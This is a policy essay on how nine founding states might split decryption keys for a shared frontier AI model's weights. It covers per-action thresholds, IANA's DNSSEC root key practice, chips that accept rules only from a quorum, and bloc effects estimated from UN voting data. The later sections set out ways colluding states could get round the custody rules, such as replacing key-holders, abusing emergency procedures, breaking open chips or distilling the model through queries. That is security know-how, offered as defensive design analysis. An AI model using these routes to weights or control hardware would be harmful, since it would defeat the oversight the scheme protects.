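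The draft treaty makes the mismatch worse, because its major decisions do not also need two-thirds of the founders. The United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone, depending on who owns the rest of the equity. Other investors can buy 23% of the equity, but companies that buy it get no votes. If companies bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, whether or not they are members, and the note is unclear on whether it carries votes. If it did not, companies would need to buy only 12% of the equity to give the United States two-thirds.

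The United States could then pass any major decision by itself, including a release of the weights or an amendment to the treaty. The other founders could protect themselves only if four of them withheld their decryption shares. A real treaty based on the draft would need to restore the founders' count and specify which equity counts towards the total.

The founders could tie control of the key to voting power by splitting the key into two pieces, as in the EU example. They would share one piece six-of-nine among themselves and the other in proportion to votes, with a threshold of two-thirds. Nobody could then decrypt without the support that a major decision needs. But the United States would have a veto over every decryption, the power that worried its allies after the June cut-off. The project would also have to issue new shares each time it sold equity, and some would go to non-founding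 members, possibly including China.

### A vote binds in law, and a key share acts directly

The comparison with international organisations is limited because a vote there changes members' legal duties, which people still have to carry out. Parliaments, courts or officials usually have time to object before the vote has its effects. The IMF's members approved an increase in quotas in 2023, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, reported in April 2026 that it had not yet taken effect and that the IMF's managing director was waiting for the US Congress to approve it.

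A threshold scheme has no such interval. When six founders combine their decryption shares, they can read the weights at once, even without a vote. A court might later rule that they broke the treaty, but it could not make the weights secret again. If four founders withhold their shares, the weights stay encrypted even after a lawful vote to decrypt. The treaty could make withholding a breach by obliging every founder to contribute its share after a valid vote, but that obligation would not itself decrypt the weights.

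Vetoes would also work differently under a key scheme than in the Security Council, where by long practice a permanent member can abstain without vetoing a decision. In March 2011 the Council authorised military action to protect civilians in Libya by ten votes to none, while Russia and China abstained. If each permanent member had held a necessary key share, those two abstentions would have blocked the decision, because a state that abstains withholds its share.

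Many international decisions depend on this kind of quiet tolerance. Payton notes that the General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, and argues that states bargain "in the shadow of the vote", knowing what would happen if they held one. Governments that share a key could bargain over decryption in the same way, but six of them would still have to contribute a decryption share, and some that would tolerate a decryption might not want to take part. The founders could allow for this by requiring seven of nine votes to approve decryption and five of nine shares to carry it out, but then five states could decrypt after losing the vote.

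## The case for a different threshold for each action

Under a single rule like six-of-nine, the six founders who can run the model for an afternoon can also publish its weights. The founders can stop running a model, but nobody can take back published weights. The action also determines who is harmed when the founders can't agree. Members without a frontier model of their own lose access if the founders can't agree to run the model, while a failure to agree on halting a dangerous one may harm countries that have no vote.

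On this view, the threshold for each action should be low when the founders can correct a mistake or when delay hurts many people, and high when a mistake is permanent. The thresholds below illustrate this for the nine founders, but nobody has proposed these exact numbers.

| Action | Founders needed (of 9) | Founders able to block it | Can the founders undo it? | Who loses if it doesn't happen |
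|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all use for 14 days | 3 | 7 | Yes, the halt lapses by itself | Anyone the model might harm, including non-members |
| Run the model inside secured hardware | 5 | 5 | They can stop, but can't recall its answers | Members with no frontier model of their own |
| Change the model or its safeguards | 6 | 4 | Yes, if they keep the old version | Users who need a flaw fixed |
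| Release the weights | 7 | 3 | No | Few people, as long as members can run the model |
| Replace a key-holder | 7 | 3 | Only if the new holders cooperate | Everyone, if shares go missing |
| Amend the thresholds | 7 | 3 | Only under the amended rules | Members stuck with a rule that doesn't work |

Halting should be easy, but it should probably take more than one founder. MacAskill's design gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, according to Forethought's note, which doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of wanting a needless halt, the chance that at least one did would be 61%. Requiring three founders would cut the chance of a needless halt to 5.3%. By the same calculation as before, three is the best threshold if failing to halt a dangerous model is between 729 and about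 59,000 times as bad as a needless two-week halt. If each founder could join only one halt a year, nine founders could halt the model at most three times a year, for a total of 42 days. For a longer stop, five founders could refuse to approve further use.

Running the model needs a quorum of five because the two mistakes are similarly bad. If the hardware keeps the weights secret, the founders can end a wrongful run, and five remains the best number unless one mistake is more than nine times as bad as the other. A quorum of five would also protect the allies' access in a dispute with Washington better than six would.

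Changing the model requires six signatures because, with only five, one founder that signs twice could let two groups approve different versions. Two groups could approve rival lists of key-holders in the same way.

A low threshold for running the model allows a higher threshold for releasing the weights, because a blocked release then does less harm. Suppose that a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a blocked decryption. With a single threshold, the earlier calculation gives six. But if members can already run the model, a refusal to release the weights might do them only a twentieth as much harm. A wrongful release is then 2,000 times as bad as a blocked one, and the calculation gives seven.

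### Five founders to run it, seven to release it

Shamir's scheme can't enforce this difference by itself. If five decryption shares open the weights inside a secured chip, the same five shares open them on an ordinary computer. The designers can get round this by splitting the key into two pieces that add up to it, much as they would to give the United States a veto:

- They share piece A among the founders so that any five can recover it.
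- They share piece B so that any seven can recover it, and they also store B inside each secured chip, which never outputs it.

To run the model, five founders send their decryption shares for A to a chip in a form that only the chip can read. The chip adds B and decrypts the weights internally. Without a chip, five founders can recover only A, which reveals nothing about the key. Seven founders can recover both pieces and release the weights.

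The difference between five and seven therefore depends on the chip. Five founders who break open a chip have both pieces. Even one founder might be enough, if it waited for an ordinary, well-meant approval and then copied the readable weights from its own machines. If the chips can't resist that, it makes little difference whether release formally takes seven founders or nine.

### The key at the top of the internet

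The fullest working example of separate thresholds is the management of the root key for the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). DNS turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and a security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that the answers are genuine. Computers use the keys at each level of the system to authenticate the keys at the level below, starting from a single root key at the top. IANA, part of the internet's coordinating body ICANN, manages the root key.

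IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the root key to sign only the short list of public keys for the top level of the Domain Name System, apart from signatures that prove someone still has the root key. One key on that list belongs to Verisign, which does the daily signing, so IANA can keep the root key locked away and bring it out about four times a year.

IANA stores the root key in tamper-resistant devices in two guarded buildings, one in California and one in Virginia. Each building has seven "crypto officers", and a device will use the key only after three of them supply their smart cards. Another seven people hold shares of a different key, which encrypts the backups of the root key. Any five of them can recover this encryption key if, for example, the devices at a site fail.

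These numbers fit the two actions, although the policy contains no argument for them. Every quarter, the officers activate the key on camera to make signatures that last at most 21 days. If too few officers were available for long enough, the signatures would run out. With a threshold of three, the officers can still activate the key when four of them are absent, but three colluders could also activate it. Recovery is rarely urgent, and people who colluded to open the backups might rebuild the root key somewhere without cameras. A threshold of five prevents four colluders from doing this, but losing three shares would make recovery impossible.

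Two other rules in the policy would be useful to governments. The first is that the holders must come from separate organisations. The second is that they must have no affiliation with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that runs the key, so the key's operators can't also approve its use. The nine founders could not fully copy the second rule, because the United States would host half of the project's computers and also hold a key share.

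The recovery holders must also prove once a year that they still have their shares. According to IANA's *Launch FAQ*, each holder typically sends a photograph of the share next to a secret phrase supplied by ICANN. The phrase shows that the photograph is recent, but not that the card still works. A government could do better by computing a decryption share for a dummy file every year.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the holders by name. Of the seven recovery holders, two come from the United States and the others from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. They volunteered as individual technical experts and don't represent their governments. If one resigns or loses interest, IANA can choose a replacement from a list of 12 backups, but a founding state can't be replaced as easily.

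The consequences of misuse differ too. Davies (2020), in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, explains that the designers worry mainly about undetected access, because IANA can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. Replacing it would be slow and difficult, since computers all over the world have the old key in their settings, but it would work. Detecting a theft of model weights afterwards would help much less.

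### When the officers could not travel

IANA spreads the officers around the world so that they can't easily collude. In early 2020 this made it hard to bring them together, first when a safe jammed and then during the pandemic. In February officers who had flown in waited while a locksmith spent about 20 hours drilling out the lock, and the signing took place four days late. Davies, who runs IANA, wrote in his slides that dispersing roles is "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat".

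On 26 March he sent a mailing list three options for the next ceremony, in order of preference. IANA could hold it on 23 April with officers from around the world, hold it on another date with only the officers living in the United States, or have staff hold it alone under the disaster recovery procedure. He was already planning for the third. Davies's slides divide the fallbacks into smaller steps. The mildest were to accept a smaller attendance, move the date or use the other building. The next were to appoint new officers, sign for more than one quarter, and go ahead with fewer than three officers in the room. As a last resort, IANA considered leaving the top level of the system unsigned.

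Staff could manage without the officers because the smart cards never leave the building. Each is kept in a deposit box inside a safe, and the officer takes home only a mechanical key to the box. The staff could ask for the keys or drill the boxes open, as they had already done for two officers who resigned.

When asked for their keys, four of the seven internet root key officers, one more than necessary, sent them to four staff members in Los Angeles who would act as their surrogates. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. The staff were to open the bags only during the ceremony, on video, so that each officer could see that the key had arrived untouched, and then courier the keys back separately. The Register reports that the officers lived in Mauritius,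 Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States.

On 23 April, as ICANN had described beforehand, seven people entered the building in California while the officers followed remotely and could interrupt. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that they produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again that year. IANA held back the later signatures until they were due, and Pavez (2020), its cryptographic key manager, reported handing the last set to Verisign on 16 November.

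Myasoedov (2020) objected in a mailing list reply that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, asked what worried him and how IANA could remedy it, and pointed out that the officers would still watch over their credentials and could step in. InfoQ (2020) suggested that a live-streamed signing by staff might be acceptable until travel resumed.

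Myasoedov had a point, even though the ceremony apparently went well. The four officers consented by posting the keys themselves, but after that they could only watch and object. If IANA had drilled the boxes, it would not have needed their consent. ICANN's board approved the plan, and IANA's policy committee had met on 6 April to approve clearer disaster recovery rules. Davies admitted in his slides that the conditions for using the staff-only procedure were not well defined. So in an emergency, the three-of-seven rule applied only as long as the organisation it was meant to restrain chose to follow it.

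Nine governments would have less reason to agree. A founder that posted its key share to the host country would in effect give the share away. If a founder refused, nobody could drill open its vault.

### Chips that accept rules from a quorum

Something similar could work for the chips that run the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to AI chips that checks what the chip is computing. An enclosure around both would permanently disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor would accept new rules only if enough parties on a fixed list had signed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within an agreed range.

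That second idea would let the founders limit what a lower threshold can do. Seven founders could decide, for example, that each member's daily limit must be between one and ten million queries, and five could then choose a figure within that range.

The parties could also change who signs. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such chips, asks for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that a scheme started by one or a few governments could bring in others without new hardware. He wants updates to be possible perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency.

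An order to halt works only if it reaches the chip, and a host government could cut the cable. Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires, so a chip stops unless it keeps receiving new signed licences. These can arrive over a one-way link, so the chip never has to send anything out. If a licence lasts three months, the host can ignore a halt for up to three months, so a 14-day halt would need licences that last days.

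*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a two-threshold scheme for states. Every approver must sign a new rule, but each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a majority can extend it. Changing the rules is therefore hard, and keeping them is fairly easy. Aarne and Petrie considered letting a supermajority write the rules instead, but they expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise write rules that slow down the chips one state depends on.

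Some commitments might need to be permanent. Dalrymple wants updates that irreversibly limit future updates, so that a government can promise never to use the mechanism for certain purposes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a minimal set of irrevocable permissions, but warn that fixing a security flaw in it would then require the users' cooperation. A promise such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" is also hard to write precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

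A commitment with an end date is less risky than a permanent one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chip owners binding their own devices to a set of rules for a fixed time, with no way to back out. If they also promise to renew well before the end, the others get early warning when someone fails to renew. The founders could likewise fix the release threshold at seven for two years at a time, and change it at the end of a term if seven turned out to be wrong.

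None of this is close to ready for a nine-state project. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development after a manufacturer starts serious work. Adding the mechanism to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the mechanism from the chip.

### The weakest path

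Unlike a single threshold, separate thresholds can let a group too small to release the weights do so by first replacing key-holders. Suppose that releasing the weights takes seven of the nine founders but replacing key-holders takes only five. States 1 to 5 can sign a list that moves the other four states' shares to offices that the five control. They then hold all nine shares and can release the weights without breaking any rule, whatever the release threshold is.

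More generally, the real threshold for release is the smallest number of founders who can get there by any route:

real release threshold = min(m for release, m for replacing key-holders, m for amending thresholds, m for changing the chips' rules, m in an emergency)

This also changes who can block a release. If five founders can replace key-holders, a founder needs four allies to block one, rather than the two it might expect from a threshold of seven.

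The last three actions in the table above therefore all need seven shares. Raising the threshold for amendments to eight would add no protection, because seven founders could first replace the other two and then amend the rules with all nine shares. Lowering any of the three thresholds to six would lower the effective threshold for release to six.

Shamir's scheme can block this path. Issuing new shares of a key takes as many old shares as using the key, so if the key needs seven, five founders could not issue new shares with only their own. But the path remains open if a project office keeps backups, or if the chips that store piece B release it to anyone on a list signed by five founders.

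The other actions on the list need the same check. Six founders can change the model. If that power covered the software on the chips, they could install a version that copies the weights out, so changes to that software should need seven founders. Five founders who can run the model might also ask it millions of questions and train another model on the answers. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but the limit on queries would have to be low enough to ensure that.

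Aarne and Petrie found such a path in their own scheme. If a few approvers were enough to extend an old rule, they could sign a strict new rule with everyone else, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of their data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a larger share of approvers for extensions, among other remedies.

Delays can slow an attack through a weak path, but they don't remove the path. If the founders may replace only one key-holder a year, five colluders who need seven shares must wait until the second replacement, which gives the others at least a year's warning. The warning helps only if the others can act on it, for instance by destroying their own shares and backups while they still hold enough to block a release.

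### Emergency procedures count too

Any custody scheme needs a plan for when key-holders can't be reached, and IANA's policy requires one. But an emergency rule that lets fewer states act is another way to release the weights, and possibly the easiest.

Suppose the nine founders agree that in an emergency they will count only the states they can reach, and that two-thirds of those can release the weights. If three founders are unreachable, four of the remaining six can release them. If any five founders can declare the others unreachable, those five can release the weights at any time. If a single official can declare states unreachable, that official could reduce the number needed to two by leaving only three founders on the list. A cyberattack on the founders' communications might have the same effect.

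The emergency rule should therefore cover only actions that the founders can reverse. It could let four founders approve running the model for a month if the others were unreachable. Releasing the weights would still need approval from seven of the original nine, and an unreachable founder would count as refusing.

Signing in advance could also reduce how often the emergency rule is needed. At the 2020 ceremony, IANA produced extra signatures to cover two more quarters. Five founders could likewise sign several months of licences and keep them sealed in different countries. A halt order would have to override these licences, since the founders might learn something alarming about the model after signing them.

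Counting absent states as refusals means that if three founders lost their shares for good, the other six could never release the weights or issue new shares. Five of them could still run the model, but only until the chips that store piece B wore out. IANA's policy calls for recovery procedures once two of the seven recovery shares are lost, leaving only the five needed. With nine shares and a threshold of seven, the founders would also reach that point after losing two, so they would do better to replace the first lost share as soon as they noticed the loss.

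## Do allied states decide independently about their shares?

The chances of release and blockage given so far assume that each founder decides independently how to use its key share. Much of the disagreement about m is over whether that is roughly true. If it is, six founders will almost never collude, and few people would want a threshold above six. But if some founders decide together, two decisions may be enough to assemble a releasing coalition of six.

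The Five Eyes countries are the most obvious bloc. In Forethought's note, MacAskill picks them as founders because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements make the five easy to bring together, but they probably also make them more likely to reach the same conclusion about a model, or to plan something without the other four shareholders knowing.

### Five founders acting as one

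Suppose there is a 10% chance that the five all join an improper release, and otherwise they all stay out. There is also a 10% chance that they all withhold their shares, and otherwise they all contribute. The other four founders decide separately, each with the same 10% chances. No founder is more likely to misbehave than it was under independence, and the only change is that the five now act together.

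The calculation uses the chances that at least one, two, three or four of the other four founders join in, which are 34.39%, 5.23%, 0.37% and 0.01%.

- Release: if the bloc stays out, the other four are too few to decrypt at any threshold from five up. If it joins, it brings five shares, and m − 5 of the others must join too. At m = 6 the chance is 0.1 × 34.39%, or 3.4%.
- Blockage: if the bloc withholds, only four shares are left, which is too few. If it contributes, 10 − m of the others must withhold. At m = 8 the chance is 10% + 0.9 × 5.23%, or 14.7%.

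| Threshold m (of 9) | Chance of improper release | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 0.52% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 0.037% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

At a threshold of six, the bloc makes a release more than 500 times as likely as when the founders decided separately, and a blockage about 12 times as likely. But at eight and nine, it makes a blockage less likely. At nine, there are five chances for somebody to refuse instead of nine, so the probability of a blockage falls from 61.3% to 41.0%. At eight, it falls from 22.5% to 14.7% for a similar reason.

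The bloc also changes which threshold is best. If states decide independently, six is best for anyone who thinks a release is between nine and 729 times as bad as a blockage. With the bloc, eight is best for the same people. Going from seven to eight lowers the chance of release by about 0.49 percentage points and raises the chance of blockage by about 4.4 points, nine times as much. Going from eight to nine raises the chance of blockage by 729 times as much as it lowers the chance of release. Six would be best only for someone who thought a release less than a ninth as bad as a blockage.

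Suppose the five governments act together only one time in ten and decide separately otherwise. The correlation between any two governments' decisions is then 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, but the chance of a release at six-of-nine rises from 0.0064% to 0.35%. A threshold of seven is now better than six if a release is more than about 14 times as bad as a blockage, whereas under independence it had to be more than 729 times as bad. Eight is better than seven only if a release is more than about 330 times as bad. Even a slight tendency to act together is therefore enough to lead many people to choose seven over six.

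### How much power the bloc has

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of each member's power under a voting rule. If key-holders add their shares one at a time, the pivotal key-holder is the one whose share completes the quorum needed to decrypt. A key-holder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

When the Five Eyes act as one, the bloc and the four other founders arrive separately, and the bloc is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. If it arrives first at a threshold of six, its five shares are one short, and the next state to arrive is pivotal. If it arrives later, one to four shares are already there, and its five bring the total to at least six. The bloc is therefore pivotal in four of the five positions, so its index is 0.8. The other four founders divide the remaining 0.2 equally, so each has 0.05.

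If the nine founders decide separately, each has a power index of one-ninth, so the Five Eyes have 0.56 between them. If the five act as a bloc, their index is 1 at a threshold of five, because they can decrypt without the other founders. It falls to 0.8 at six, 0.6 at seven, 0.4 at eight and 0.2 at nine. At eight and nine, the five would have more power if they decided separately, because each could then withhold its share independently.

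The index treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so it captures the effect of the threshold rule but not of politics. It is most useful for spotting a bloc that makes other members irrelevant, and MacAskill's plan may create one. He suggests that a small group of other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, because together they would bargain better and could be a stronger check on American power. If all eight other founders kept that coalition going after the project began, they could decrypt without the United States at any threshold up to eight. The bloc's index would then be 1 and the American index 0. If the bloc had a 10% chance of choosing a release, the chance of a release without the United States would also be 10%, and raising m from five to eight would not reduce it.

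### Measuring agreement in the General Assembly

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure which states act alike, mostly from votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest measure is an agreement rate. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* compares every country with the United States on the 95 resolutions put to a recorded vote that year. A country scores one point if it voted the same way as the United States, half a point if it was absent or one of the two abstained, and nothing if they voted on opposite sides. Its agreement rate is its total divided by 95.

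Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed a second measure, S, in 1999. It treats votes as points on a line and measures how far apart two states are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. It works like this:

1. Count a vote against as −1, an abstention as 0 and a vote in favour as 1.
2. For each resolution, take the difference between the two states' numbers and square it. The result is 0 for the same vote, 1 if one state abstained, and 4 for opposite votes.
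3. Add up the squares, divide by four times the number of resolutions, and subtract the result from 1.

In 2024, Britain and the United States voted the same way 64 times and on opposite sides 13 times. In another 18 votes, one abstained and the other did not. If these outcomes count as differences of 0, 2 and 1, the squared differences add up to 52 + 18 = 70. The maximum possible total for 95 votes is 380, so the similarity score is 1 − 70/380 = 0.82, where 1 means identical voting.

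| Founder | Same vote as the US | One abstained | Opposite votes | Agreement rate | S (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64 | 18 | 13 | 77% | 0.82 |
| Canada | 58 | 25 | 12 | 74% | 0.81 |
| Australia | 58 | 21 | 16 | 72% | 0.78 |
| Germany | 56 | 23 | 15 | 72% | 0.78 |
| Netherlands | 55 | 23 | 16 | 71% | 0.77 |
| South Korea | 57 | 19 | 19 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Japan | 50 | 25 | 20 | 66% | 0.72 |
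| New Zealand | 50 | 18 | 27 | 62% | 0.67 |

The values of S are worked out from the State Department's counts. Germany and the Netherlands each missed one vote, which S leaves out.

These figures give little support to the idea of a Five Eyes bloc. Three of its members are at the top of the table, but New Zealand is at the bottom, below all four chip-supply countries.

### Ideal points

Agreement rates and S both depend on which resolutions come up for a vote. If the Assembly votes on ten texts about Israel one year and three the next, a state's agreement with Washington can change even if neither government has changed its views. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) introduces a measure designed to avoid this problem. It gives each state a position, called an ideal point, on a single line that reflects the state's attitude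 to the US-led liberal order.

The method assumes that a state's vote depends on Z = βθ + ε, where θ is the state's position on the line, β is how sharply the resolution divides states along that line, and ε is chance, a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two cut-off points turn Z into a vote.

Suppose the United States dislikes a resolution, β = 1, and a state votes against the resolution if Z is above 1, votes for it if Z is below 0, and abstains in between. A state at position 2 would vote against it 84% of the time and for it 2% of the time. A state at position 0 would vote against it 16% of the time and for it half the time. If β were 0, both states would have the same probability of casting each vote, so their votes would contain no information about their positions.

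A computer then searches for the positions, values of β and cut-off points that best fit all the recorded votes. Resolutions repeated each year in nearly the same words make positions comparable across years, because a change in how a state votes on them suggests that its position has changed. The method also assumes that a state's position in one session is close to its position in the session before.

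Chupilkin's re-estimate, which runs to 2025, scales positions so that the average over all states and sessions is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The distances he reports put the United States at about 2.2 on average since 2001. Britain lies between 0 and the United States.

The two kinds of measure can give different results. Chupilkin had four language models vote on 5,555 Assembly resolutions and compared their votes with those of states. China is the permanent member of the Security Council closest to GPT-5 since 2001 when measured by S, because both support nearly every resolution. Russia is closest when measured by ideal points, because that method gives more weight to the most divisive resolutions.

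### What changed in 2025

Recent votes suggest that the eight founders other than the United States might be the bloc to worry about. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a Ukrainian resolution that condemned Russian aggression. According to TRT World's *UN Shenangians*, the resolution passed by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions, and its supporters included Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and every European country but Hungary. So all eight of the other founders voted for it.

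The gap grew over the rest of the year. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) counts 170 American no votes out of 187 recorded votes, 43 of them cast alone. The article is not very reliable, since it also claims that the United States cast no such votes in 2024, when it cast 51. But other analyses found the same trend. Digi24's *Răsturnare de ordine mondială*, a Romanian report on a study by the polling company Focaldata, lists Canada, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Britain as countries that moved well away from American positions in 2025.

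The United States accounts for most of the movement. *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026) makes this point in its title, and its summary adds that most countries' votes have not changed. If all nine states had drifted apart, every coalition of key holders would be harder to assemble, but if only the United States moved, the other eight may be as close to one another as before.

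The Security Council offers a small test of this, because Britain, Japan and South Korea all sat on it with the United States in 2024. In the State Department's record of votes on 54 drafts that year, Japan and South Korea voted the same way every time. Britain abstained on two drafts that they supported. The United States differed from Japan and South Korea on five, including three that it vetoed. Agreement on the Council is always high, because members negotiate compromise texts to avoid a veto, as the report notes, and 30 of the 54 votes were unanimous. But the three allies agreed with one another more often than any of them agreed with the United States.

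Australia has moved closer to the European members on one issue that divides them from the United States. Brangwin reports in *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape* that Australia went from opposing or abstaining on resolutions about the Palestinian territories to supporting them, and that it recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025.

These alignments may not last. *STABILITY OR CHANGE?*, a study of 169 states between 2009 and 2024, finds that agreement with the United States fell under Trump and rose under Biden. A treaty that fixes the threshold m for decades would have to work under both kinds of president.

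### Whether votes say anything about keys

A vote in the Assembly has few consequences for a government because the resolutions are not binding. A state can vote against the United States and still share intelligence with it. Capital Economics' *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2026* reports that voting alignment between the United States and its allies fell from a record high under Biden to a record low in 2025, but finds no sign in the allies' reactions to American tariffs, or to the seizure of Venezuela's president, that the core alliances were breaking apart.

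States that vote alike can also be hostile to each other. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) points out that Greece and Turkey had the most similar ideal points of any two NATO members in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus. Their speeches to the Assembly that year were openly hostile. A designer using only the voting data would have put the two countries in one bloc.

Agreement rates also depend on the agenda. About 16% of the resolutions that went to a vote in 2024 concerned Israel, so a country's position on Israel has a large effect on its rate. IGCC, a University of California research institute, complains that the State Department's figures give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority, and too little to the many resolutions that pass without a vote. Votes also depend on what else is in a text. In 2024, 55 states opposed a resolution on the harm done by unilateral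 sanctions, but in July 2026 only the United States and Israel voted against a declaration on urban development that included a paragraph urging states not to impose them, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026).

A more basic problem is that agreement does not imply correlation. Two states that each vote in favour 90% of the time, and pay no attention to each other, will still agree on 82% of resolutions. In Chupilkin's study, the country with the highest S for GPT-5 was Timor-Leste, at 0.98, because both support almost everything. The bloc model requires an estimate of how much more likely one state is to refuse when another refuses. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, add that S and ideal points compare states through their positions and miss wider patterns in who sides with whom. Germany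 and the Netherlands agree with the United States about equally often, but that does not show whether they disagree with it on the same resolutions.

Abstentions would also need different treatment. The State Department gives half a point for an abstention because persuading a country to abstain can be a diplomatic success, and IGCC describes states that stay away from a vote to avoid offending either side. In the Ukraine vote of February 2025, 16 states were absent. A key-holder that stays away withholds its share, so a researcher using votes to predict blockages should count anything except a vote in favour as a refusal.

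Neither measure has much bearing on collusion, because six governments planning to copy the weights in secret would have no reason to vote alike beforehand and good reason to avoid it.

### Costlier evidence: sanctions and war

Governments lose trade when they join a sanctions coalition, so joining one is better evidence than a vote of what they will do under pressure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, all nine founders imposed sanctions or export controls on it within weeks, including Germany, which had been buying about half its gas from Russia. The United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making tools to China in October 2022, and within a year the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls, although their own companies make many of those tools. The chip controls are close to what a low threshold is meant to guard against, because the United States asked its allies to help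 deny China a technology and two of them agreed.

When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement and set up a payment channel to keep trade going. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing access to the American market. The practical result was much the same as if their governments had followed Washington.

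The Five Eyes have also split over whether to go to war. In 2003 the United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq, while Canada and New Zealand refused to take part. Germany also refused. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands sent troops after the invasion. If that pattern is typical, only three of the Five Eyes act as a bloc.

All these cases concern pressure on an outsider, usually a rival. The founders would probably stand together against Russia or China, and a request to decrypt for use against either might well get nine shares. It is much less clear how they would behave if the country losing access were one of the nine. The evidence also makes coalitions look easier to assemble than they are, because proposals that Washington dropped after sounding out its allies leave no public record.

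### Shared intelligence, suppliers and hardware

Key shares can fail together even if the governments holding them disagree about everything. Assembly votes and sanctions don't show this kind of correlation, and designers can do more to reduce it than to reduce political alignment.

Shared intelligence can lead several governments to make the same mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American, British and Australian intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a custody project, a false report that a model was dangerous could lead all the Five Eyes countries to withhold their shares, and a false report that a rival was about to attack could lead them all to approve a release. Governments with shared information can still decide differently, as Canada did when it stayed out of the war despite having access to much of the same reporting. The founders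 could reduce the risk by giving each key-holder its own technical staff with access to test the model, so that nine decisions don't depend on one agency's assessment.

The risk from shared suppliers is easier to quantify. Suppose that any company's key-storage device has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that lets a thief copy every key share stored on it, and a 1% chance of a flaw that destroys them. If all nine founders buy from one company, each kind of loss has a 1% chance each year, whatever the threshold. If three companies each supply three founders, a six-of-nine scheme fails only when at least two companies have the same kind of flaw in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.03% for each kind.

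Raising the threshold to seven with the same three companies makes theft almost impossible, because all three companies' devices would have to be flawed. But losing three shares would then block decryption, so a flaw in one company's device would be enough, and the chance of that is about 3% a year. With a threshold of seven, no company should supply more than two founders, so the nine governments would need to find at least five companies they all trust.

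A supplier also answers to its own government. If three allies kept their key shares on American cloud services, or on devices that need a regular licence from an American company, a letter like the one Washington sent Anthropic in June could stop those allies from contributing their shares. The United States could then block a six-of-nine decryption without persuading any of them. Similar pressure led European companies to leave Iran.

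If every founder runs the decrypted model on chips of the same design, one method of extracting the weights works in all nine countries, and a thief can choose the worst-guarded building. Using more suppliers of key-storage devices would not prevent this. The founders could reduce the risk by running the model in fewer places, but they would then depend more on the hosts.

### Counting blocs before states

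Allied states that might act as a bloc, either to release the weights or to block their release, limit the choice of m in the same way as an equal number of faulty states. With nine founders, no threshold prevents a bloc of five from releasing the weights alone and also from blocking release alone. Only m = 5 prevents a bloc of four from doing either. Six-of-nine works if no bloc has more than three members, and seven-of-nine works if none has more than two.

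The founders should list the likely blocs before they debate the quorum threshold, m. The table uses the same 10% chances for four guesses about which states act together.

| Founders acting as one | Release at 6 of 9 | Blockage at 6 of 9 | Release at 7 of 9 | Blockage at 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0064% | 0.83% | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| Any three, such as the US, UK and Australia | 0.16% | 4.8% | 0.013% | 11.4% |
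| The Five Eyes | 3.4% | 10.0% | 0.52% | 10.3% |
| All except the US | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a six-of-nine threshold, cutting the largest bloc from five members to three lowers the chance of a release by a factor of about 20 and halves the chance of a blockage. Raising the threshold to seven and leaving the bloc at five lowers the chance of a release by a factor of less than seven and doesn't reduce the chance of a blockage. So spreading key-holders across blocs would help more than raising the threshold.

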